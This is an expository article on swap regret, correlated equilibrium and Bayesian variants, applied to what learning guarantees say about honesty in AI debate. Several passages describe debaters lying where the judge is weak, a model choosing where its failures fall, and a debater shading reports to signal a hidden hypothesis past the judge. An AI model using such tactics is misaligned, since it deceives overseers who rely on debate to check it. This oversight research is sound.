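# Swap regret over very large action spaces and the conditional honesty of learned policies

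## What are external regret, swap regret and correlated equilibrium?

Online learning is a branch of computer science and game theory about making repeated decisions without knowing what comes next. A program chooses, sees how the choice turned out and chooses again, and later rounds may not resemble earlier ones. No method can guarantee a high score under these conditions, but a method can guarantee a score not much below what some simple alternative behaviour would have earned on the same history. The method's regret is the amount by which its score falls short of that alternative's.

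Kinds of regret differ in which alternative rules they compare the learner with. External regret uses every rule of the form "always play X". Swap regret uses every rule of the form "whenever you played X, play Y", with Y chosen separately for each X. Swap regret is relevant to the honesty of AI debaters because X could be a true argument and Y a false one.

### The repeated round

Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2023), in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, use a protocol that is standard in the field. There are $N$ actions and $T$ rounds, and round $t$ goes like this:

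1. The learner picks a probability distribution $x_t$ over the actions, where $x_t[i]$ is the probability of action $i$.
2. The environment picks a reward $f_t[i]$ between 0 and 1 for every action $i$.
3. The learner earns the average reward under its distribution, $\sum_i x_t[i]\, f_t[i]$, and sees the rewards.

The literature usually calls the environment the adversary. It need not be hostile, but the guarantees have to hold even if it is.

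The learner has good reason to randomise, because an environment that can predict its next action can assign a payoff of 0 to that action and 1 to all the others (Hartline, 2026, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*). The learner then receives nothing, while some action that it played in at most half of the rounds would have received at least 1/2 per round on average.

AI debate fits this protocol. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems on questions too complex for people to check alone. Two AI debaters argue about a question, and a judge decides which did better. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats this as a game with one table of rewards per debater, where each action is a whole argument. The entry $A[i,k]$ in the first debater's table is the reward it gets from the judge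 for arguing $i$ when its opponent argues $k$. If the opponent draws its argument from a distribution $y_t$ in round $t$, then argument $i$ has expected reward $f_t[i] = \sum_k A[i,k]\, y_t[k]$ in that round. Each debater's environment therefore consists of the opponent and the judge together.

These tables are too large to write down. Chen and colleagues put $N$ at $2^n$ for a response of length $n$, with $n$ in the hundreds or thousands, and $2^{300}$ is already about $2 \times 10^{90}$. If the debaters answer each other over several turns, an action is a complete plan that specifies a reply to everything the opponent might say, so $N$ is even larger.

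Regret is defined even if the rewards change arbitrarily from round to round, so each round can have a new question or a new judge. But the equilibrium results below require the same game in every round.

### Regret against fixed actions and against swaps

External regret is the gap between the learner and the best single action in hindsight:

$$\text{external regret} = \max_{j}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(f_t[j] - \sum_i x_t[i]\, f_t[i]\Bigr).$$

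For swap regret, let $\pi$ be any function that assigns to each action a replacement (possibly the action itself). Wherever the learner put probability on $i$, the swap function moves that probability to $\pi(i)$:

$$\text{swap regret} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i x_t[i]\,\bigl(f_t[\pi(i)] - f_t[i]\bigr) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \max_j \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t[i]\,\bigl(f_t[j] - f_t[i]\bigr).$$

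The two expressions are equal because $\pi$ picks a replacement for each action separately. For each action $i$, Roth (2025), in *Minimizing Swap Regret*, collects the rounds in which the learner played $i$, finds the action that would have done best on those rounds alone, and swaps $i$ for it. Blum and Mansour introduced the name "swap regret" in *From External to Internal Regret* (2007), which also gives a simple way to turn any learner with low external regret into one with low swap regret.

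Internal regret is more modest. It allows one replacement and leaves everything else as it was, as when an investor wishes that every purchase of one particular stock had been a purchase of another:

$$\text{internal regret} = \max_{i,j}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t[i]\,\bigl(f_t[j] - f_t[i]\bigr).$$

External, internal and swap regret are all special cases of $\Phi$-regret. Given a set $\Phi$ of rules for changing what the learner plays, $\Phi$-regret is the most that any one rule in $\Phi$ would have added to the learner's average reward. For external regret, $\Phi$ contains the $N$ constant rules ("play $j$, whatever you were about to play"). For internal regret, it contains the $N(N-1)$ rules that redirect one action to another, plus the rule that changes nothing. For swap regret, it contains all $N^N$ functions from actions to actions. These functions include the constant rules and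 the single redirections, so swap regret is never smaller than external or internal regret. Blum and Mansour note that swap regret is at most $N$ times internal regret.

A small history shows how far the measures can come apart. A debater has three arguments, A, B and C. It plays one of them with certainty in each of five rounds, and the judge's rewards are these:

| Round | Argument played | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
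|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The debater earned 0.5 in each of the first four rounds and 1 in the last, for a total of 3. Always arguing A or always arguing C would also have earned 3, and always arguing B would have earned 1. No fixed argument would have earned more than the debater did, so its external regret is $(3-3)/5 = 0$.

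We compute swap regret by grouping the rounds by what the debater argued. In rounds 1 and 2 it argued A and earned 1 in total, where C would have earned 2. In rounds 3 and 4 it argued B and earned 1, where A would have earned 2. In round 5 it argued C, and no other argument would have earned more. The best swap function replaces A with C and B with A, leaves C alone, and earns 5 instead of 3, so swap regret is $2/5 = 0.4$. Internal regret allows only one of the two replacements and comes to 0.2. The debater did as well as any fixed argument would have, but it missed two-fifths of the available reward because of a pattern in its own choices.

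### Internal regret when N is huge

Some authors, including Hartline, use "internal regret" and "swap regret" for the same thing. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) lists several definitions that have gone by the name "internal regret". The difference hardly matters with three actions, but it matters a great deal with $2^{300}$.

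A learner that ignores its rewards and plays every action with probability $1/N$ in every round has internal regret of at most $1/N$, because redirecting one action moves only $1/N$ of the probability and so can't add more than that to the average reward. For a debater that emits random strings of 300 bits, this bound is about $5 \times 10^{-91}$. Its swap regret can still be close to 1. If one argument always earns 1 and all the others earn 0, the debater earns $1/N$ on average, while replacing every argument with the winning one would earn 1.

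Peng and Rubinstein point out that the definitions agree up to factors polynomial in $N$, so if one kind of regret vanishes as $T$ grows, the others do too. This helps little when $N is extremely large and the realistic target is a fixed accuracy, such as a swap regret of 0.05.

Chen and colleagues make the same observation about uniform play and therefore require both internal and external regret to be low. This rules out the random debater but doesn't guarantee low swap regret. Suppose a debater never uses an argument twice. In every round, the argument it plays earns 1/2, some other argument, new each time and never played, earns 1, and all the rest earn 0. Any fixed argument earns at most 1 in total, while the debater earns $T/2$, so external regret is negative once $T$ exceeds 2. Internal regret is only $1/(2T)$, because replacing any one argument improves at most one round, but swap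 regret is 1/2. This example requires at least $2T$ possible arguments, which a debate can easily provide.

### Coarse correlated and correlated equilibrium

Regret is a property of one learner's history. When several players learn in the same game, their regrets determine what kind of equilibrium their joint history approximates.

Imagine a mediator who draws one action for each player from a joint distribution $\mu$ and privately recommends to each player its own part of the draw. Write $s$ for the full list of actions, $s_p$ for player $p$'s part, $s_{-p}$ for everyone else's, and $u_p$ for player $p$'s reward. The distribution $\mu$ is an $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium if, for every player $p$ and every fixed action $d$,

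$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\bigl[u_p(d, s_{-p})\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\bigl[u_p(s)\bigr] + \varepsilon .$$

It is an $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium if, for every player $p$ and every swap function $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\bigl[u_p(\pi(s_p), s_{-p})\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\bigl[u_p(s)\bigr] + \varepsilon .$$

Coarse correlated equilibrium only limits what a player can gain by deviating before hearing the recommendation. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who has heard the recommendation and worked out what it reveals about the others' actions still can't gain more than $\varepsilon$ on average by deviating. Robert Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974 as a relaxation of Nash equilibrium that lets the players' actions depend on related private signals.

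Hartline gives an example of a coarse correlated equilibrium that is not a correlated equilibrium. It is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores −6 for both players. A mediator tosses a fair coin to choose between (scissors, paper) and (paper, scissors). Each player who obeys averages 0. Always playing rock also averages 0, and always playing paper or scissors does much worse because of the ties, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to play paper knows that the other player has scissors, and can turn a certain loss into a certain win by playing rock, so it is not a correlated equilibrium.

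The link to regret takes only a few lines. Let all the players learn at once for $T$ rounds. Define $\mu$ by picking one of the $T$ rounds uniformly at random and then drawing each player's action from the distribution which that player used in that round. For player $p$, let $x_t$ be its own distribution in round $t$ and $f_t[i]$ the expected reward of action $i$ against the distributions of the others. Then for any swap function $\pi$,

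$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\bigl[u_p(\pi(s_p), s_{-p}) - u_p(s)\bigr] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_i x_t[i]\,\bigl(f_t[\pi(i)] - f_t[i]\bigr).$$

Swap regret is the maximum of the right-hand side over all swap functions $\pi$. If every player's swap regret is at most $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by applying a swap function, so $\mu$ is an $\varepsilon$-correlated equilibrium. External regret is the maximum over constant functions only. If every player's external regret is at most $\varepsilon$, $\mu$ is an $\varepsilon$-coarse correlated equilibrium. Neither result requires the players to know one another's rewards.

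Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra gave the first learning procedure that leads to correlated equilibrium in 1997. Their related work on forecasting supplied the idea of regretting a swap. If it rained on only 40% of the days when a forecaster said "70%", the forecaster should have said "40%" on those days. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) gave a simpler procedure. Each player looks at their last action $j$ and switches to another action $k$ with a probability proportional to what they would have gained by playing $k$ every time they had played $j$.

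Approximate correlated equilibria have the same problem as internal regret when they are defined by single replacements. Hart and Mas-Colell define them this way, which is harmless in their setting because the error goes to zero in a fixed finite game. But if each player has $N$ actions and $\varepsilon$ is fixed, players who all choose uniformly at random meet this definition whenever $\varepsilon$ is at least $1/N$. They don't automatically meet the definition that uses full swap functions.

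Only the history of play as a whole approaches equilibrium. In Hartline's rock-paper-scissors game, two players who take turns best-responding to each other can cycle through the six untied outcomes forever. Their averaged play approaches a correlated equilibrium, even though their play keeps changing from round to round.

### Scoring, feedback and the adversary

Results on swap regret can look contradictory when they rest on different versions of the protocol.

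Regret can be computed on the distribution $x_t$ or on a single action $a_t$ drawn from it. The formulas above use the distribution, weighting every action by its probability. Blum and Mansour prove their lower bound for drawn actions and leave open whether low regret is easier to achieve when it is computed on the distribution. Dagan and colleagues, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, showed in 2023 that it is far easier for a fixed accuracy.

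Blum and Mansour also remark that the two versions have the same expected regret if the adversary doesn't react to the learner's draws. This is true for any one swap function fixed before the draws, but it can be far from true for the best swap function chosen afterwards. For example, suppose a learner plays uniformly over a billion actions for a thousand rounds, and independent fair coins set each action's reward to 0 or 1 in each round. The learner will almost certainly never draw the same action twice, so the best swap function can replace each drawn action with one that earned 1 in that round, and regret on the drawn actions is about 0.5 per round. When regret is measured on the distribution instead, the best swap function replaces every action with the single action that earned the most overall, and regret is only roughly 0.1 per round. A language model that samples long arguments is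 in much the same position as this learner, since it rarely produces the same text twice.

With full-information feedback, the learner sees the reward of every action after each round, as in step 3 of the protocol, whereas with bandit feedback it sees only the reward of the action it drew. Debate looks like the bandit case by default, because the judge scores only the argument the debater made and not the $N-1$ others it might have made.

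Hartline describes a standard workaround, in which the learner divides the observed reward by the probability of the action it drew and records 0 for every other action. These estimates are correct on average, but they are very large when the drawn action was improbable. A learner that reserves a share $\delta$ of its probability for exploring all $N$ actions evenly can face estimates as large as $N/\delta$. Dagan and colleagues report that, even for external regret, reaching a fixed accuracy with bandit feedback needs a number of rounds proportional to $N$, while a number proportional to $\log N$ is enough with full information.

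The last difference is how much the adversary may react. An oblivious adversary fixes all its rewards before the first round, possibly at random. An adaptive adversary chooses them based on the learner's earlier play. Peng and Rubinstein add a strong adaptive adversary, which also sees the current distribution $x_t$ before it sets the rewards for the round. An algorithm's guarantee is stronger if it holds against a stronger adversary, and a lower bound is stronger if a weak adversary can already enforce it. In a debate the opponent also learns and responds to earlier play, so a guarantee against an oblivious adversary would not be enough. Peng and Rubinstein note that a guarantee against the ordinary adaptive adversary is enough for the equilibrium results.

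## What would a no-swap-regret guarantee say about a debater's honesty?

A debater with low swap regret could not have earned much more reward by consistently replacing some of its arguments with others. If the replaced arguments were false and the replacements true, this limits how much reward the debater lost by arguing falsely. Whether it also limits how often the debater made false arguments depends on how much more the judge would have rewarded the true ones.

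### An example with easy and hard questions

Suppose that half of a debater's questions are easy and half are hard, and that the debater can tell which is which. It has three actions, with these rewards from the judge:

| Action | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, short argument | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| True answer with quotation | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| False answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

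The debater uses the short argument on every easy question and the false answer on every hard one, so its average reward is $(1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6$. The best fixed action averages 0.5, so external regret is −0.1 and doesn't reveal a problem. But replacing every false answer with the quotation would raise the reward on hard questions from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7 in half of the rounds, or 0.35 on average. The short argument already earns the maximum on easy questions, so no other replacement helps, and swap regret is 0.35.

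Fixed actions are a weak comparison here because each does badly on at least one half of the questions. The debater adapts to the question and gains more by adapting than it loses by lying. A swap function doesn't receive the question either, but it does receive the debater's choice of answer. Since the debater gives the false answer only on hard questions, a rule for replacing false answers applies only to hard questions. Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) point out in *The Hidden Game Problem* that, for games of this kind, the use of this information also separates correlated from coarse correlated equilibrium.

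The example treats "false answer" as one action across many questions, which is a simplification for a model that writes free text.

### From swap regret to a share of falsehoods

Assume that every action is either true or false, and let $F$ be the set of false ones. Let $\tau$ be a swap function that replaces each false action with a true one and leaves the true ones alone. The share of rounds in which the policy argues a falsehood is

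$$q = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i\in F} x_t[i].$$

The judge margin $\gamma$ is the average extra reward that the judge would have given the true replacement, over the rounds where the policy argued a falsehood:

$$\gamma = \frac{\sum_t\sum_{i\in F} x_t[i]\,\bigl(f_t[\tau(i)] - f_t[i]\bigr)}{\sum_t\sum_{i\in F} x_t[i]}.$$

Applying $\tau$ would have added exactly $\gamma q$ to the debater's average reward. No swap function can add more than the swap regret, which is at most $\varepsilon$. So $\gamma q \le \varepsilon$, and if $\gamma$ is positive,

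$$q \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma}.$$

In the example $q$ is 0.5, $\gamma$ is 0.7 and swap regret is 0.35, so the bound holds with equality. If the debater still lied only on hard questions but had a swap regret of at most 0.05, it could lie in at most 7% of rounds. The limit gets much weaker when the judge barely prefers the truth:

| Swap regret $\varepsilon$ | Margin 0.7 | Margin 0.1 | Margin 0.02 |
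|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 50% | no limit |
| 0.01 | 1.4% | 10% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.14% | 1% | 5% |

Keeping the share of falsehoods below $q$ requires a swap regret of at most $\gamma q$. With a margin $\gamma$ of 0.1 and a target $q$ of 1%, swap regret can be at most 0.001, far below the 0.05 that might seem acceptable for a game score.

A policy is conditionally honest here if, wherever it argues a claim, replacing a truth with a falsehood would not have increased its reward and replacing a falsehood with a truth would have. Low swap regret guarantees the first condition, up to $\varepsilon$, with any judge. Even a policy that always lies satisfies it, since it has no truths to replace. The second condition requires the judge to reward truths more, by a positive margin, than the falsehoods they replace.

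The margin also has to come from one fixed replacement per false action. Suppose a debater gives the same false answer to two equally common kinds of question and earns 0.5 each time. A quotation would have earned 0.9 on the first kind and 0 on the second, and a calculation would have earned 0 and 0.9. On every question, one of these true answers would have earned 0.4 more than the false one. But always switching to the quotation would average only 0.45, as would always switching to the calculation, so this debater lies in every round and has no swap regret. Even when a true answer would have won each time, the bound applies only if the debater's choice of false answer carries enough information to pick the right true one.

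### What an average leaves open

A limit of 1% still allows 10,000 false arguments in a million debates and doesn't restrict where they occur. One policy might lie on a random 1% of questions and another on the 1% where a lie does the most damage. If the margins are equal, both have the same swap regret from lying. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raises this problem for guarantees from learning theory in general, which usually give a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ and treat the failures as randomly distributed. The worst case for safety is a capable model that controls where its failures occur. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) therefore assume the worst outcome for every error and rely on such a bound only where a few errors can't do serious harm.

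Overseers could multiply each round's rewards by a weight between 0 and 1 that reflects the stakes, but only if they can recognise the important questions beforehand. The same algebra, with the margin weighted in the same way, would then bound the weighted share of falsehoods.

The margin depends on which questions the policy lies about. A judge might favour the truth by 0.5 on average over all questions but by only 0.01 on the questions where a particular policy argues falsehoods, and the bound uses the 0.01. A margin measured on a random sample of questions can therefore badly overstate the margin for a policy that has learned where the judge is weak. Stating a limit before seeing the policy would require a margin that holds on any set of questions the policy might select.

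A debater can also mislead without arguing anything false. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that wins debates while conveying something unrelated to the question. In the paper's protocol, the debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and its opponent can challenge any report. The judge rejects a challenged report only if it is off by more than a set tolerance, so the debater can shade its reports up or down within that tolerance to signal a hidden hypothesis. The amount signalled in one round is small, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A no-swap-regret guarantee does not rule this out, because shaded and unshaded reports earn the same reward. Nor does it constrain other choices among true arguments that the judge rewards equally, such as which facts to present and in what order.

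### Where the margin comes from

A falsehood is a dominated action if one particular truth earns a higher reward whatever the opponent argues. *Mean-based* learners rarely play an action whose past rewards are clearly lower on average than another's. According to *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023), they play dominated actions in only a vanishing share of rounds. The false answer in the first table is dominated because the quotation earns a higher reward on both kinds of question, so a mean-based learner would drop it even without a no-swap-regret guarantee. The guarantee matters more for falsehoods that sometimes earn a higher reward than every truth.

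Whether the truth earns a higher reward also depends on the opponent, since a lie that nobody challenges may receive the maximum reward. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) accounts for the opponent in a result close to the $\varepsilon/\gamma$ bound. In each debate, a Proposer names one of two possible answers and argues for it, a Responder argues against it, and the judge declares a winner. The paper assumes that a Proposer with the correct answer can always find arguments that no Responder can overturn. A round is irrefutable if the Proposer names the correct answer and gives such arguments for it.

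The Proposer's regret is the number of rounds it loses. The Responder's regret is the number of rounds it loses minus the number of irrefutable rounds, which it could not win. Exactly one debater loses each round, so the two regrets add up to the number of rounds that were not irrefutable. Every wrong answer falls in one of those rounds, so the number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two regrets. This bound does not require dividing by $\gamma$ because a verdict is worth a full point, but it compares the debaters with perfect play, which is a harder standard than swap regret.

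Lechner and colleagues also show what happens if the Responder plays badly. The debaters face the same question repeatedly, and each time the Proposer picks an answer and one of two arguments. The decisive argument makes the judge rule for the true answer whatever the Responder does, while the indecisive one leaves the verdict entirely to the Responder. If the Responder always agrees with the Proposer, a Proposer that starts with the wrong answer and the indecisive argument wins every round and has no reason to change. With a random start this happens a quarter of the time, so the expected number of wrong answers is at least $T/4$, even though the Proposer expects to lose at most 1.5 rounds in total. In the runs that go wrong, the Proposer earns the maximum in every round, so its swap regret is zero, and the margin is also zero. If the Responder always disagrees instead, the expected number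 of wrong answers is at most 1.5.

Another approach is to design debate rules that reward telling the truth. In *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or right, and the process repeats on it. The judge checks whether the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one level to the next, and at the end judges one small claim directly. In round $k$ the prover gains or loses an amount proportional to $r^k$, with $r > 2$.

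An honest prover can guarantee itself some minimum reward. If the estimator is dishonest, its numbers must eventually contradict the truth, and the reward for catching this outweighs everything from earlier rounds. If the prover lies, a competent estimator can choose probabilities that the prover can't tell apart from the true ones, so the prover's guesses about their errors do no better than a coin flip and earn about zero.

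That margin may be tiny once rewards are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If an argument tolerates errors of up to 0.1 in its subclaims, $r$ has to be at least 10. Over five rounds the total could then range from −111,110 to 111,110, while an honest prover that catches the estimator in the first round gets 10. After scaling, the margin is about 0.00005. Keeping falsehoods below 1% from that margin alone would require a swap regret of about 0.0000005. The protocol does reward honesty, but the incentive might barely affect a learner with a realistic error tolerance.

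### When the judge prefers the falsehood

In the example with easy and hard questions, if the judge gives the false answer on hard questions a score of 1 instead of 0.2, the debater that lied on hard questions averages 1, the highest possible score, and has zero swap regret. An honest debater that uses the short argument on easy questions and the quotation on hard ones averages 0.95. Its swap regret is 0.05, because replacing the quotation with the false answer would have gained 0.1 in half of the rounds. A learner that gets its swap regret below 0.05 therefore can't keep playing this honest policy.

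The proof of the $\varepsilon/\gamma$ bound also works with truth and falsehood exchanged. If all the questions were hard, replacing any truth with the false answer would gain at least 0.1. A debater with a swap regret of 0.01 would then have to lie in at least 90% of rounds, and a learning algorithm with lower swap regret would raise that minimum.

With both kinds of question, the one exception is a debater that always gives the quotation, even on easy questions. It averages 0.5, and it would also average 0.5 if it replaced the quotation with either of the other actions, so this debater is honest and has no swap regret. This is possible only because it ignores the question, and it gives up half of the available reward.

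Occasional mistakes by the judge do damage as well. Suppose that the judge errs in a share $\beta$ of rounds, where a falsehood may earn up to 1 more than the truth, and otherwise pays at least $\gamma$ more for the true replacement. Replacing all the falsehoods gains at least $\gamma$ on each one in a well-judged round and loses at most 1 on each one in a misjudged round. The net gain can't exceed $\varepsilon$, so the share of falsehoods is at most

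$$\beta + \frac{\varepsilon + \beta}{\gamma}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the limit is 10% if the judge is perfect. It rises to 32% if the judge errs in 2% of rounds, because a few large undeserved wins can offset many small losses by the same false argument.

Lechner and colleagues find a similar sensitivity in a different setting, where two cooperating debaters must infer the judge's standard from the verdicts. For every $d$, they construct a case in which the debaters can make as few as $d$ mistakes if all the verdicts are sound, but must make a number proportional to $kd$ if $k$ verdicts are wrong. In ordinary online learning, $k$ wrong labels add only about $k$ mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. Debaters do worse partly because they see only the verdict, not the correct answer.

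Systematic bias is harder to deal with than scattered mistakes. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated pleasant claims as probable and unpleasant ones as improbable. Irving agreed that this could defeat the method even before training is considered, and suggested looking for protocols that withstand some classes of bias. Much of the work on regret in debate does not address the problem. Lechner and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues and Buzaglo and colleagues both assume the equilibrium answer is correct. Experiments so far offer only partial support for relying on the judge.

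Low swap regret protects the learner, so a debater's low swap regret protects the debater's own reward. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) considers, among other cases, a sender who chooses what information to reveal to a receiver who learns from experience how to act on it. If the receiver has no swap regret, the sender's payoff is capped. This suggests that a judge who learned with low swap regret would have some protection against manipulative debaters.

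### Untruthful swap regret

The bound counts false arguments, whether the debater is lying or sincerely mistaken. Buhl and colleagues likewise define honesty as giving correct answers, and UK AISI lists a better formal definition of honesty among its open problems. Such a definition would have to refer to what the debater knows.

Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, does bring in private knowledge, and the name of the resulting quantity, "untruthful swap regret", makes it sound like a measure of lying. The setting is a Bayesian game, in which each player learns a private *type* before acting. A debater's type could be what it knows about the question. Its policy in round $t$ specifies a distribution $x_t(\theta)$ over actions for every type $\theta$, and $u_t(\theta, a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ for a player of type $\theta$. Averaged over rounds,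 untruthful swap regret is

$$\max_{\psi,\,\phi}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Bigl[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim x_t(\psi(\theta))}\,u_t\bigl(\theta,\phi(\theta,a)\bigr) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim x_t(\theta)}\,u_t(\theta,a)\Bigr].$$

The function $\psi$ represents misreporting, making a player of type $\theta$ follow the part of its policy meant for type $\psi(\theta)$. The function $\phi$ represents disobedience, replacing the resulting action with another that may depend on the true type. If there is only one type, regret against these deviations is ordinary swap regret. If $\psi$ always returns the true type, it is what Fujii calls type-wise swap regret.

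Type-wise swap regret already closes two loopholes. The debater that gave one false answer to two kinds of question had no swap regret, because neither the quotation nor the calculation was a good replacement for both. If the type identifies the kind of question, $\phi$ can substitute the quotation for one and the calculation for the other, and the regret is 0.4. The debater that always quoted has a type-wise swap regret of 0.5 under the judge who prefers falsehoods on hard questions.

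Considering misreports can reveal regret that type-wise swap regret misses. Suppose that the judge rewards only short arguments in odd rounds and only quotations in even rounds, on easy and hard questions alike. A debater gives the winning kind of argument on easy questions but always gives the short one on hard questions. On hard questions it earns 1/2 on average, and always quoting would do no better, so its type-wise swap regret is zero. But if it treated hard questions as it would have treated easy ones, it would win every time. That would gain 1/2 on the hard questions, which are half of the total, so its untruthful swap regret is 0.25.

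The matching equilibrium, called a communication equilibrium, adds a step to correlated equilibrium. Each player first privately reports a type to a mediator, who bases the recommendations on all the reports. In equilibrium, no player can gain by misreporting, disobeying, or both. Roger Myerson and Françoise Forges developed the idea in the 1980s. Fujii proves that if every player's average untruthful swap regret is at most $\varepsilon$, their joint history of play is an $\varepsilon$-approximate communication equilibrium. The learning doesn't require an actual mediator.

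Fujii also gives an efficient algorithm. With $K$ types and $N$ actions, its average regret after enough rounds is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max\{\log K,\ N\log N\}}{T}},$$

and a lower bound shows that this rate is optimal up to a constant factor in the setting of the paper. Private knowledge is cheap in this bound, since the number of types enters only through its logarithm. The number of actions enters directly, which rules out applying the algorithm to $2^{300}$ possible arguments.

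Truthfulness towards a mediator is very different from honesty towards a judge. The mediator asks players what they know so that it can recommend actions that suit them, and a debater's actions are directed at the judge. When the judge gives a payoff of 1 for the false answer on hard questions, a debater could truthfully tell the mediator that the question is hard and that it knows the right answer, receive the recommendation to argue the false one, and obey. It gets 1 in every round, so its untruthful swap regret is zero, even though it has deceived the judge on every hard question.

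Equilibrium doesn't guarantee even that players report their private information honestly. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*, describes a game in which two players each know a private bit and report a bit. Both get 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Two players who always lie get the highest payoff available, so neither has any untruthful swap regret. Whitmeyer uses the game to examine the revelation principle, the standard result in economics that any equilibrium outcome of a mechanism can also arise from a mechanism in which players report what they know and truthful reporting is an equilibrium. The second mechanism can still have other equilibria in which everyone lies. Whitmeyer shows that a designer who can make unrestricted payments to the players can remove these extra equilibria while giving up almost nothing, provided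 that the players' types are independent, each player cares only about their own type, and money enters everyone's payoff additively.

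## Why ask for more than external regret when a debate is zero-sum?

If a judge awards each debate to one side, one debater's gain is the other's loss. Low external regret then seems enough, because of a classic result about zero-sum games. If both players have external regret of at most $\varepsilon$, their average strategies form an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by changing strategy while the other keeps to its average. Each debater's average play is therefore nearly optimal, whatever its swap regret.

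There are three reasons to ask for more anyway. Training rewards may not be zero-sum, developers don't deploy the average of past play, and a strategic opponent can exploit some learners that have low external regret.

### Rewards for more than winning

Developers often reward more than the verdict. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a game between an attacking and a defending language model. The game is zero-sum except for extra rewards for correct formatting and, for the attacker, faithful revision. The paper interprets these rewards as penalties that enforce constraints on a zero-sum game. That interpretation is exact only in the limit where the penalties become infinitely heavy.

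The result about average play survives some additions to the rewards, such as a penalty for the length of a debater's own argument. Suppose that one debater earns $r(i,k) + g(i)$ and the other earns $-r(i,k) + h(k)$, where $g$ and $h$ are these penalties. Subtracting $h(k)$ from the first debater's reward and $g(i)$ from the second's makes the rewards sum to zero, so the result applies to the new rewards. It also applies to the original ones, because neither debater can affect the amount subtracted from their reward by arguing differently, and so their regret is unchanged.

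Terms that depend on both arguments together are more dangerous. Hartline's rock-paper-scissors game with a score of −6 for ties resembles a debate in which both sides lose points for repeating each other. In the coarse correlated equilibrium described earlier, neither player has external regret, but a player told to play paper should switch to rock. The players' average strategies are also far from a Nash equilibrium. If both players drew independently from their averages, which are half paper and half scissors, each would score −3 per round on average, and either could raise its own score to 0 by always playing rock.

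Conditional mistakes can occur in zero-sum games too. *Convergence of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in Self-Play* (Paes Leme, Piliouras and Schneider, 2024) gives an example in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. Both players always show the same sign, and each sign comes up a third of the time. Every fixed action breaks even, so external regret is zero, and each player's average strategy is optimal. But a player who switched from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors to rock would win every round.

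In two-player zero-sum games, Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria give the players the same payoffs, and coarse correlated equilibria have optimal average strategies. Hartline states that the three kinds of equilibrium coincide in these games, but their joint distributions can differ, as this example shows. A zero-sum reward can therefore protect a debater's average score and still allow the kind of mistake made by the debater that lied only on hard questions.

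### The average is not the deployed model

A developer normally deploys one version of a model, often the latest. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that players' actual strategies can cycle or behave chaotically while their averages converge. The developer could save every version and pick one at random for each debate. This does exactly as well against a fixed opponent as the average strategy, but any single version may be easy to beat.

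Low swap regret can make the individual versions good. Paes Leme and colleagues study symmetric zero-sum games, where the players have the same actions and swapping places swaps their rewards. In almost all such games, if both players start the same way and use the same no-swap-regret algorithm, they play close to a Nash equilibrium in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates this. Under multiplicative weights, where an action's probability grows exponentially with its total past reward, play circles the equilibrium without settling, while under Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret algorithm it converges. In both runs, each action's average frequency is one-third. But with multiplicative weights, the two copies of the algorithm choose the same action too often, and each of the three ties has a frequency of 0.120 instead of 0.111. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1,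 replacing every action with the one that beats it would have gained about 0.045 per round.

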